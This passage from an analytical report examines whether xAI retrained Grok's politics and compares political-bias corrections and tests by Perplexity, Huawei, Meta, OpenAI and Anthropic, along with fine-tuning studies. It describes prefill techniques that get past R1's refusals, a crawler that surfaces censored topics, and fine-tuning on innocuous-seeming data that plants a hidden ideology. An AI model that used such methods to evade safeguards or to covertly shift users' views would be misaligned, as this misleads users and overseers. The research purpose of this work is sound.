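The cards use product names, while Musk often refers to foundation models by version number, so it is hard to match his promises to particular releases. In July 2025 he promised more selective training data for V7, but none of the cards mentions V7. BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*, a machine-made summary of an article from the Chinese outlet Machine Heart, describes a later foundation model, V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion weights and training data from the coding tool Cursor. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards both mention the Cursor data, and the 4.6 card describes a "1.5T-scale" family, so both are probably based on V9-Medium. BestHub also reports that Musk criticised the quality, coverage and proportions of the data for a smaller predecessor, v8-small. These are ordinary technical complaints, though those about coverage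 or proportions could also be partly political.

Musk spoke much more freely about the politics of the finished models. He promoted Grok 4.20 as "BASED" and "non-woke", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes his description of Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. "Based" is praise for blunt opinions, which conflicts with the company's test for Grok 4.5, under which an opinion counts as bias if the model should have stayed neutral. The Grok 4.20 card has no political score to check Musk's claim against.

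He later called the company's training corpus strong and unique, according to a paraphrase in The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. He gave this as the reason he would be surprised if a rival outperformed Grok 4.7. That model was to have 2.1 trillion weights, up from 1.5 trillion in the previous family. A model of that size probably required a new pretraining run, which would have given the company another chance to change the corpus.

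In November 2026 Musk wrote that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and was in reinforcement learning. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes him as saying that "a lot of cleanup was needed on the SFT data", the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Musk mentioned no political purpose, and the cleanup could equally have involved removing biased answers, broken code or duplicates. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, he conceded that Grok 4.8 would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5 and expected Grok 5 to surpass it within two or three months.

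### Did xAI keep the promise?

The training-data summaries are fairly good evidence that xAI did not rewrite its entire corpus for Grok 4.5, as a literal reading of the promise would require. If it had, model-written text would make up most of the corpus, and the company should have reported it as synthetic data. Instead, xAI identified public internet data as the primary source, and wrote in August that it uses synthetic data for targeted purposes, including filling gaps. xAI might count a rewritten web page as public data, but that would be a misleading answer on a form required by law. The summaries don't cover Grok 4.7 or 4.8.

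A smaller correction is much harder to rule out. xAI could have rewritten a few million pages on politics and recent history, used them in mid-training and accurately described them as internally generated data. It could also have dropped some news sites or fine-tuned the model on answers that its tutors had corrected. Any of these would be consistent with everything in the model cards and summaries.

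The company's silence about such a correction is weak evidence against it. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that xAI made one, and a 20% chance that it would have mentioned the correction if it had, the silence multiplies the odds of a correction by 0.8, lowering its probability to about 44%. Musk's silence might be stronger evidence, since he readily announces technical work. In November he told his followers about the company's rewrite of its reinforcement-learning software in C and C++, and a finished corpus of corrected human knowledge would have been a far bigger achievement to announce.

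No document therefore shows that the promised retraining took place. The company has trained new models on new data, including text that earlier Grok models wrote, but this was already becoming normal practice before Musk promised the retraining.

### What outside tests can attribute to the weights

Political tests of Grok could provide evidence of retraining that the documents lack, if they could separate the effects of the weights from those of the system prompt and web search. In July 2025, Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing language models, asked Grok 4 and three rivals how far they agreed with 2,500 political statements. All four scored left of centre, though Grok was further right than most and chose extreme answers more often than the others. An average can hide this tendency because strong opinions on both sides can cancel out.

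The test used the API, so the public Grok bot's instructions should not have affected the result. This supports the inference from the New York Times analysis that the public bot's rightward lean came largely from those instructions. Without the same test of an earlier Grok model, the result cannot show whether xAI had already trained the model to lean further right. The questionnaire format is also a weakness, because Törnberg and Schimmel found that a model may adapt its answers to whoever appears to be asking.

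Even a test through the API may not isolate the effects of training. In the Grok 4 Fast model card, xAI says it places a fixed prompt before every conversation, including those through the API, and adds the developer's instructions after it. The prompt includes a reminder of the company's safety policy. If it also contains instructions to be politically objective, as Microsoft's catalogue entry suggests, a tester who sends no system prompt will attribute the effect of those instructions to the model's training.

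In one of its safety audits, xAI added system prompts that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 32% of the cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4, which xAI attributes to Grok 4.20 being better at following instructions. A model that follows harmful instructions more reliably will probably also follow political instructions in a system prompt more reliably, which would make its public answers weaker evidence about its weights.

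Grok 4.20's answers also depended on the user's beliefs. In another test, the company took real conversations, such as one about UFO sightings, and made two versions of each in which the user held opposite beliefs. The single-agent version of Grok 4.20 gave substantially different answers in 35% of the pairs, about the same as Grok 4. A political test that doesn't vary the user's apparent opinions could make this dependence look like a fixed lean.

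In an October 2026 study by Convovo, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 election races when it had web access, but declined to choose in 27 of 30 when it didn't.

At first sight, this suggests that the slant comes from retrieval. Grok's searches for Musk's opinions in July 2025 showed that retrieval can bring in one person's politics. When AFP tested that behaviour, Grok warned that the New York candidate Zohran Mamdani's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision", but most of its answers did not mention Musk, according to the AFP report carried by Space Daily.

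But the weights could produce the same pattern. The pretraining data for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 ended in January 2026, before most parties had chosen their candidates for November. If Grok 4.7 has a similar cutoff, it may have learned a preference in training but been unable to apply it until a web search supplied the candidates' names, parties and positions. The system prompt could also be responsible, for example by instructing the model to answer directly once it has found sources.

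Grok chose a candidate without the web in only three races, far too few to settle the question. Even if it picked the Republican in all three, its true rate of picking Republicans could be as low as 37% by the usual 95% standard, because at that rate it would pick three Republicans in a row about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

The 92% figure also measures how consistent Grok's choices were, but doesn't show how strong the preference behind them was. Suppose the model gives each Republican a fixed advantage b over the Democrat, and the candidates' other qualities add a normally distributed random difference with standard deviation σ. The model then chooses the Republican in a share Φ(b/σ) of races, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A share of 92% corresponds to b ≈ 1.4σ. If the model otherwise rates the candidates about equally, σ is small, and even a slight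 preference produces nearly uniform choices. That preference might be barely noticeable in longer answers.

Researchers could separate these explanations by turning off the search, giving Grok the same short profile of each candidate, and then swapping only the party labels. If Grok still favoured whichever candidate had the Republican label, the search results could not be the cause, though the prompt still could. Repeating the test with results from a different search engine would show how much xAI's own retrieval adds.

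None of these tests can establish when a preference entered the weights unless older versions remain available. PulseAugur's *xAI silently rebrands Grok models, increasing costs and altering behavior*, a machine-written news summary, reports that xAI retired eight model names in May 2026 and redirected requests for them to other models without an error message. If that is right, a researcher who reran an old political test under the same model name could have mistaken the replacement for a retrained version of the original.

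## Corrections announced by Perplexity, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

A researcher who wants to compare Grok before and after a retraining depends on xAI to keep the old version running. Anyone can run both versions of DeepSeek-R1, because their weights are public. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the original in January 2025, and a month later Perplexity, an American AI search company, published a version it had retrained to remove Chinese state censorship. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have since claimed progress against left-right bias, a much vaguer target than state censorship.

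### How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time at a much lower cost, but on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests it refused to answer or repeated the Chinese government's position. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* notes that this also affected business questions, such as what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia's share price. According to eWeek, Perplexity's team wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". In its model card for *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

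Some of the censorship came from filters on DeepSeek's servers rather than from the model's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters that interrupt or overwrite answers in DeepSeek's official app. The API had filters as well. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent 646 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese to R1 through the API, and in some cases got the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Downloading the model and running it elsewhere avoids these filters, but not the refusals and party-line answers that DeepSeek trained into R1, which Perplexity targeted.

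*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity retrained R1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. It ran the classifier on prompts from users who, according to Neowin, had agreed to let the company train on their prompts. It kept 40,000 that the classifier confidently marked as sensitive and threw out any with personal information. For each prompt, it produced reasoning in R1's usual style followed by a factual answer, and fine-tuned R1 on the results.

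The reasoning mattered because R1 usually skipped it when refusing. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning was missing from 96% of refusals by a smaller version of R1 with 70 billion weights, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's output. The paper also shows that R1 can describe the Tiananmen protests in detail if a tester starts its reasoning with "I know that". The information was still in the weights, so Perplexity mostly had to train the model to use it, which probably explains why 40,000 examples were enough.

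The Decoder noted that Perplexity did not disclose where the new answers and their reasoning came from. This omission matters because, if another company's model wrote them, R1 1776 may have picked up that model's tendencies. It is also unclear what a "factual" answer would be when a user asks whether Taiwan is a country.

### What Perplexity tested

Perplexity tested its model and several others on 1,000 prompts about commonly censored topics, and had people and language models judge whether the answers were evasive or censored. The judges found censorship in about 85% of the original R1's answers and in none of R1 1776's. The rates were about 73% for DeepSeek's V3, about 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini and zero for GPT-4o.

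If the test prompts were a random sample of what users ask on these topics, zero in 1,000 would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But the test measured only whether the model answered, so a model that gave the American government's position on every question about China would also have scored zero.

The retraining did little damage to the model's other abilities. R1 1776 and R1 differed by a few tenths of a percentage point on three of four standard tests. On the fourth, a mathematics competition, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 80.96%. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is about a third of one problem.

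Outsiders can repeat this comparison with their own questions. *R1dacted* (2025) provides about 10,030 English prompts that reliably trigger censorship in R1, and a tester could give all of them to both R1 and R1 1776. Nobody can withdraw R1, so users who dislike the correction can go back to it. It's harder to find out why R1 1776 gives a particular answer, since the model card includes neither the 40,000 training examples nor the test questions.

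### Censorship in the compressed version

Rager and colleagues wrote a program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, to find forbidden topics without a list of test questions, which can only cover subjects that somebody thought to include. The program writes the start of the model's answer, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and lets the model continue. It keeps the first ten items and removes duplicates. It then has the model write six requests about each new item and counts the item as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time. Each forbidden item becomes the starting point for another round.

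The crawler was first tested on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data is public. It found about 30 of the 36 topics that the developers had trained the model to refuse. Asking Tulu 3 for a list worked almost as well, but the same question did not reveal the Chinese political topics in R1.

The researchers then tested the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. A copy compressed from 16 bits per weight to 8 refused ten clusters of topics, including human rights, the Chinese political system and the COVID-19 pandemic, while the uncompressed model refused none of them. When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed copy skipped the reasoning and apologised that it could not answer, while the uncompressed model explained the protests.

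This kind of compression, called quantization, halves the memory a model needs, here from about 140 to 70 gigabytes, and developers expect it to leave the answers nearly unchanged. In a common scheme, a group of weights shares a step size s, and the program rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of s. Suppose s is 0.004 and fine-tuning has raised a weight by 0.001. About three times in four, the weight will round to the same value as before the fine-tuning, and otherwise it will jump by the full 0.004. The average change across many weights stays about the same, but the individual changes become much coarser. That may be why the old refusals returned, though Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation.

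The researchers saw similar refusals through Perplexity's own API, so the problem also affected its customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. The company's claim had been true of the model it tested but not of the one it was selling access to. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

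Rager and colleagues did not run the crawler on the full model with 671 billion weights, so the finding may not apply to it. The crawler detects only refusals, so it would miss a fluent but slanted answer. It also can't distinguish a refusal that the developer intended from one that training produced by accident. The researchers couldn't have used it on Grok or ChatGPT, because those APIs don't let a tester write the start of the model's answer.

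### Huawei's retraining in the opposite direction

In September 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which it had made from the same open weights with Zhejiang University. DeepSeek apparently had no part in it. Reuters reports Huawei's claim that the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" in blocking common harmful content, a category that included politically sensitive material along with toxic speech and incitement to crime. (Another team had already used the same name for a different model, described in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).)

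The method resembled Perplexity's. According to Zhejiang University and Huawei's project page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the developers built a training set in Chinese and English from Chinese and foreign laws and "core values", with written reasoning and safe replies. They trained R1 on it and then used reinforcement learning. Huawei said general performance fell by less than 1%.

The two companies disagreed about whether the original R1 was too restrictive or too permissive. Perplexity counted refusals on sensitive Chinese topics as failures and found R1 much too restrictive. Huawei counted blocking such topics as a success and gave its own model an overall safety score of 83%, which it said was 8 to 15 points higher than the scores of competing models, including the original R1. The two results are not exact opposites, because Huawei's score covers many dangers besides politics (TechRepublic's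 *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* counts 14 types of threat). But the labels "uncensored" and "safe" are hard to interpret without knowing what each company counted.

Huawei's success rate fell to 40% when testers disguised their requests with role-play, invented scenarios or codes. The training apparently changed how R1 responds to recognisable questions more than it changed what R1 knows. The developers published the weights, so outsiders can check the claim, but running the model requires at least eight of Huawei's specialised servers.

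### Meta's claims for Llama 4

Meta announced a correction of left-right bias with its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It wrote in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated subjects because of the training data available on the internet. It wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue and favour neither.

Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also reported that unequal refusals, in which the model presumably answers one side's question but not the other's, fell below 1% on a set of debated questions, and that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to Grok's.

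The first two results are not independent, because a model that hardly ever refuses has few chances to refuse unequally. The third is closer to what most people mean by bias, but Meta gave only a ratio. Strongly leaning answers could have fallen from 40% in Llama 3.3 to 20% in Llama 4, which would still leave many, or from 4% to 2%, which would hardly matter. Meta also did not report which way the remaining answers leaned. Grok was an odd model to compare against, since xAI could change its politics with a new system prompt, and did so three months later.

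Meta described its post-training in some detail, but only as a way to improve general quality. It dropped more than half of its fine-tuning examples because they were too easy, then did a light round of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on harder prompts. It didn't say which step had reduced the political lean. If the company was right to blame internet text, it could have corrected the lean in the pretraining data, in post-training or in both. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists broad data sources, including public Facebook and Instagram posts, but gives Meta no point for identifying the public datasets it used.

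Outsiders can download and test Llama 4, but not with Meta's questions, which the announcement doesn't include. Anthropic ran its own test on Llama 4 Maverick and recorded refusals in 9% of cases, the highest rate of the six models it compared. This doesn't prove Meta's figure wrong, because refusal rates depend heavily on the requests. Anthropic asked for persuasive essays and jokes as well as answers, and a model may decline to write propaganda for a position it would readily explain.

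Critics questioned Meta's goal. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "a pretty blatant ideological play" to please the Trump administration. The same article mentions a 2023 study in which an earlier Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers, which makes Meta's statement about all leading models look too sweeping. 404 Media objected that Meta was concerned with a left-leaning bias when far more research documents discrimination by race, gender and nationality. That is a fair criticism of Meta's priorities, though models can have both problems.

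The most specific complaint came from GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ rights organisation, which told Axios that some of Llama 4's answers referred to conversion therapy. This discredited practice is meant to change people's sexual orientation, and all major medical organisations have condemned it. GLAAD did not show that the retraining caused these answers, but one would expect such errors if a company rewards a model for presenting two sides and doesn't teach it when the evidence supports only one.

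### OpenAI's test for ChatGPT

OpenAI set itself an even broader target in October 2025, when it wrote that ChatGPT "shouldn’t have political bias in any direction". Its test has about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode scores every answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
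- amplifying the political feeling in the prompt
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side and leaving out others that deserve a hearing
- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. That would put their scores roughly between 0.075 and 0.1. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so it's hard to know how much of the remaining score is real bias.

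The company also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed any sign of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, an overall rate just under 0.01% would mean that nearly 10% of the political replies were biased. OpenAI did not publish the share of political conversations, so readers cannot estimate that rate.

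OpenAI found that emotionally charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. It attributes this difference to the models, but the prompts may be partly responsible. In the border example, the liberal user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative user asks why it doesn't use the military against an invasion. Nobody can say for certain that the two are equally provocative. An independent panel could rate the prompts for intensity, but it would need all 500.

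Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI measures conduct, such as voicing opinions and echoing the user's emotional language, without ever defining bias. OpenAI would presumably answer that the five faults are its working definition. They are sensible things to avoid, and the fourth concerns the substance of an answer. But a model that avoids opinions and emotional language can still select its facts badly. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI developed the framework mainly for English and the United States, using its own internal definitions.

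OpenAI disclosed little about how it achieved the improvement. It said it designed the evaluation for both testing and training its models, so it may have rewarded GPT-5 for satisfying a similar rubric. If so, the better score would partly show that the model had learned the rubric, and a separate test would be needed to show that users get fairer answers. GPT-5 thinking also graded its own answers along with those of other models. OpenAI published only a few sample prompts and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, which isn't enough to repeat the measurement.

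### Anthropic's traits and its comparison with rivals

Anthropic has published much more of what it asks of its model, including examples of the character traits it has trained Claude to have since early 2024. One is to discuss abortion, gun control and immigration without taking sides. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints, and a third is to accept that it is not Claude's place to push people to challenge their own perspectives. Some readers will disagree with these traits. A teacher, for example, might think that a good tutor does challenge people's perspectives.

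Anthropic also published the prompts and grading instructions for its paired-prompt test, so outsiders can rerun it. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic regards these four scores as practically equal. GPT-5 scored 89%, well ahead of Llama 4.

Anthropic also counted how often the models acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, and Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 in 31% to 35%. These results depended more on the choice of grader than the even-handedness results did. Across the models, the scores given by Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.76 for opposing views and 0.86 for even-handedness.

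Grok's 96% and the result of xAI's own test, in which at least 36% of Grok 4's paired answers showed some bias, can both be right. xAI used mirrored questions about what is true, while Anthropic had the model argue for a position in many of its prompts. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favor one side when asked what is true. Anthropic also gave Grok one short request at a time, so the result doesn't cover the bot that replies to threads on X.

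Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, connects Anthropic's publication to political pressure. The Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", and David Sacks had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. This pressure may well explain the timing of the publication, but it can't explain why the training started, since that was in early 2024. Fortune corrected the article on this point.

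Before the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it still trains the traits first, then reinforces them through the system prompt, and runs evaluations before each launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 scored 95%, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*. A gain of a point or two over 2025 could easily be chance. That autumn, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) a connection to Democracy Works, which supplies ChatGPT with registration deadlines and voting locations.

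### What independent testers found

Most of these numbers come from the companies that made the models. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the Washington think tank Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a Pew quiz, asked every question three times, and compared the answers with results from 2024. The mainstream chatbots, including Llama, still leaned left, and only Grok had moved noticeably to the right.

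This is only weak evidence against the strongest reading of Meta's claim, because a quiz requires the model to pick an answer, whereas Meta had promised that Llama would explain both sides. Grok moved right on the Political Compass but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz. Brookings attributes Grok's shift to fine-tuning, but the quizzes can't establish that, and the New York Times's experiments point to the system prompt.

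Arya, an openly conservative chatbot from the social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question, so a company can push a model to the right. But Arya answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently and sometimes garbled the options, producing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Truth Search, an openly conservative chatbot from Trump's platform Truth Social, relies on Perplexity's search engine. It cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, and still scored as left-leaning, so at least in this case, changing the sources did little to change the answers.

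Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* placed Grok 4 and its three rivals left of centre. The test took 20 minutes and cost $280, so independent measurement is cheap if someone publishes the questions, as Promptfoo did.

Brookings criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for a lack of transparency and calls for a shared industry standard. The criticism fits OpenAI better, because Anthropic published its test and invited others to use it.

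### Is an owner's correction anything special?

Defenders of Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's training data can cite these cases to argue that his plan is no different. Every developer selects data, and every selection favours somebody's values. If no neutral model exists, an owner who corrects his chatbot is only replacing other people's choices with his own. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* praises R1 1776 for adapting a model to its users' values, not for removing values altogether. *Six misconceptions about large language models* rejects the idea that R1's censorship is a superficial layer over a neutral model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models internally and found a feature that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, and another for "American exceptionalism".

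The reply is that a published standard applied to both sides differs from an owner's verdict on particular facts, because the standard can produce results the owner doesn't like. Anthropic's test scored two competitors slightly above its own models. OpenAI's found that charged liberal prompts influenced its models more than charged conservative ones did, a result conservative critics could quote. Musk offered no rule that could have gone against him when he called Grok's answer "objectively false."

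The cases support this distinction only in part:

| Correction | Published standard | Does it apply to both sides? | What outsiders can rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's R1 1776 | A general promise of factual answers | No; it covers topics that China censors | Both models, with their own questions |
| Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Laws and "core values" | No | Both models, with their own questions |
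| Meta's Llama 4 | Present both sides of contentious issues | Yes | The model, but not Meta's test |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Five faults to avoid | Yes | A few sample prompts |
| Anthropic's Claude | A list of traits and desired behaviours | Yes | The full test, through the API |

Huawei's case shows that a published standard can still be one-sided. China openly requires its models to reflect "socialist values", and that rule protects the ruling party from criticism.

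Treating both sides alike can also conflict with accuracy, which is GLAAD's complaint about Llama 4. xAI's mirrored questions about political violence raise the same problem. Anthropic tries to deal with this by asking Claude to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be factually accurate everywhere. It's a good rule, but somebody has to decide where a consensus exists, so Anthropic also judges particular facts, though less visibly than Musk does.

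R1 1776 is a hard case for anyone who judges a correction by whether the company published its standards. Perplexity took the subjects that the Chinese government forbids, decided which answers were factual and trained the model to give them, without publishing the answers or a rule for judging them. By that test R1 1776 should look worse than Llama 4, yet most people outside China would probably call it an improvement on R1. That is likely because the evidence about Tiananmen doesn't depend on Perplexity, and because anyone who distrusts R1 1776 can still use R1. Neither reason helps much with the status of Taiwan, where Perplexity's choice of words is a political choice.

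Musk's defenders are therefore right that there is no untouched model to go back to, but Perplexity's and Anthropic's corrections are still easier to defend than his because outsiders can catch the company in a mistake, as Rager and colleagues caught Perplexity. Anthropic is open about its aims, but not about the cause of each change. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered Brookings' quiz questions, while Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused. The researchers could only suggest that Anthropic might have added safeguards. They couldn't tell from its published traits whether the refusals came from new training, a new system prompt or an unintended side effect.

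## Experiments that change a model's politics through training

Researchers train copies of one model on different data and ask each copy the same questions, so they know which data changed the answers. They have found that a little data can change a model's politics a lot, and that it is much harder to change one answer without changing others. Most of these experiments use smaller models and far less data than a company like xAI would, so the size of an effect may not carry over.

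### Rozado's partisan chatbots

In February 2023 David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, built RightWingGPT, a chatbot with the opposite of ChatGPT's politics. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his account of it. He fine-tuned Davinci, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, to favour the traditional family and low taxes and to oppose big government and drug legalisation. He used only about 5,000 examples, according to a press report in Slashdot's *Researcher builds RightWingGPT to highlight potential bias in AI systems*.

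Rozado (2024) repeated the experiment in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and three datasets. Each dataset also included answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written on request.

| Model | Main sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, left-leaning books | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, right-leaning books | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
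| DepolarizingGPT | A think tank and a book that try to integrate both sides | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

After two passes through the data, the partisan models scored on the intended sides in 11 political questionnaires, and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre. RightWingGPT's training data would make up less than a millionth of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Rozado tested only the models' politics, so the experiment doesn't show whether they also became less accurate.

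A change in questionnaire scores after training can depend little on what the training text says. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often shifted the scores of four model families significantly regardless of the content, and that Mistral's scores shifted in every task. Rozado's result is less open to this doubt because opposite data moved the same model in opposite directions.

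Fine-tuning of this kind has since become routine. For *PoliTune*, Brown University researchers fine-tuned models on Truth Social posts to move them right and on posts from Reddit's political forums to move them left (Brown University, *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, 2024).

### Rewarding truth

A separate reward model often supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, examined whether rewarding truth alone would produce a political lean. They started from three Pythia models, which are open base models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained each on four collections of true and false statements, which covered Wikipedia facts, science, questions that models tend to answer falsely, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods.

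This training raises the reward for the true statement in each pair relative to the false one. The researchers then compared the rewards for left-leaning and right-leaning statements across 13,855 political pairs that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. On average, left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, and larger models usually leaned further left.

Fulay and colleagues had already removed the few openly political items from the training data. They also trained a very simple model that uses only three-word sequences. It reproduced the lean for the obvious facts, so writing style may explain that case, but its results for the other three collections showed no clear relationship to the original results. The lean also varied by topic, from strong on labour unions to reversed on the death penalty.

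*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers one explanation: a model trained for honesty will correct false claims, which can look like bias if one side makes more of them. That may well apply to climate change, but it doesn't explain the results on labour unions or the death penalty, where people disagree largely about values. Perhaps the base models had already learned which opinions tend to appear in accurate, well-edited text. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

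The researchers used models that are tiny by current standards, and they did not train a chatbot with the reward models. But if the pattern holds in larger models, a company that rewards "truth-seeking" could unintentionally push its chatbot to the left.

More recently, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded even treatment directly. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, they give a model paired requests from opposing sides and use reinforcement learning to make its replies match in tone and depth. They report that this substantially reduces covert bias, including on tests they had not trained for, while keeping the model helpful. But rewarding matching replies has the same weakness as xAI's mirrored questions, because the evidence sometimes favours one side.

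### Training towards a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a representative public. They first measured preferences by asking a model to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving $10 and the United States introducing a carbon tax. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ². In this kind of model, the probability of choosing x over y is

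P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A large gap between the means makes the choice nearly certain.

The researchers then simulated a citizens' assembly. A language model played citizens with a range of profiles from US census data, and the researchers recorded how the votes split on each question. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to reproduce those splits, so if 70% of the simulated citizens preferred an outcome, the model should choose it 70% of the time. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased. As a side effect, a measure of how far it acted on its own utilities fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

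No real citizens deliberated, so the target depends on how well a language model can imitate them. But the procedure, like a published standard, can produce results that a chatbot's owner doesn't like.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to match real Americans' survey answers. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly all others, but the models' free-form answers did not discernibly change, because they had been trained only to choose lettered options. A company could therefore improve its chatbot's multiple-choice score without users noticing a difference in what it writes.

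### From one political topic to the next

Political positions tend to go together, and a model trained on one can pick up others. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 questions and partisan answers about a single topic. They filtered out questions that touched on other topics and used GPT-4 to judge whether the fine-tuned models' answers leaned left or right. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 also leaned strongly right on science. Training on just 100 examples could shift a model's answers on other topics, and partisan examples still had an effect when they made up 2% of the training data.

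Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied four small models to find out why training on one political topic spreads to a model's answers on others. They compared left- and right-trained versions and found "general political neurons", units whose activity differed on all six topics they tested. When they copied the right-trained activity of these units into the original model, its answers moved to the right on every topic. Freezing the units during fine-tuning reduced the spread. On Llama-3.1-8B, their measure of it fell by about a third, from an average of 0.63 to 0.42. A company with access to the weights could use this method, but most of the spread would remain.

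The training text doesn't have to be openly partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers that passed content moderation. They then had a model score the fine-tuned model's political lean on ten subjects the training had not covered.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
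|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics, in academic prose | 200 | 0.19 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics, in academic prose | 200 | 0.17 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.14 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.13 to the left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 0.15 to the left |

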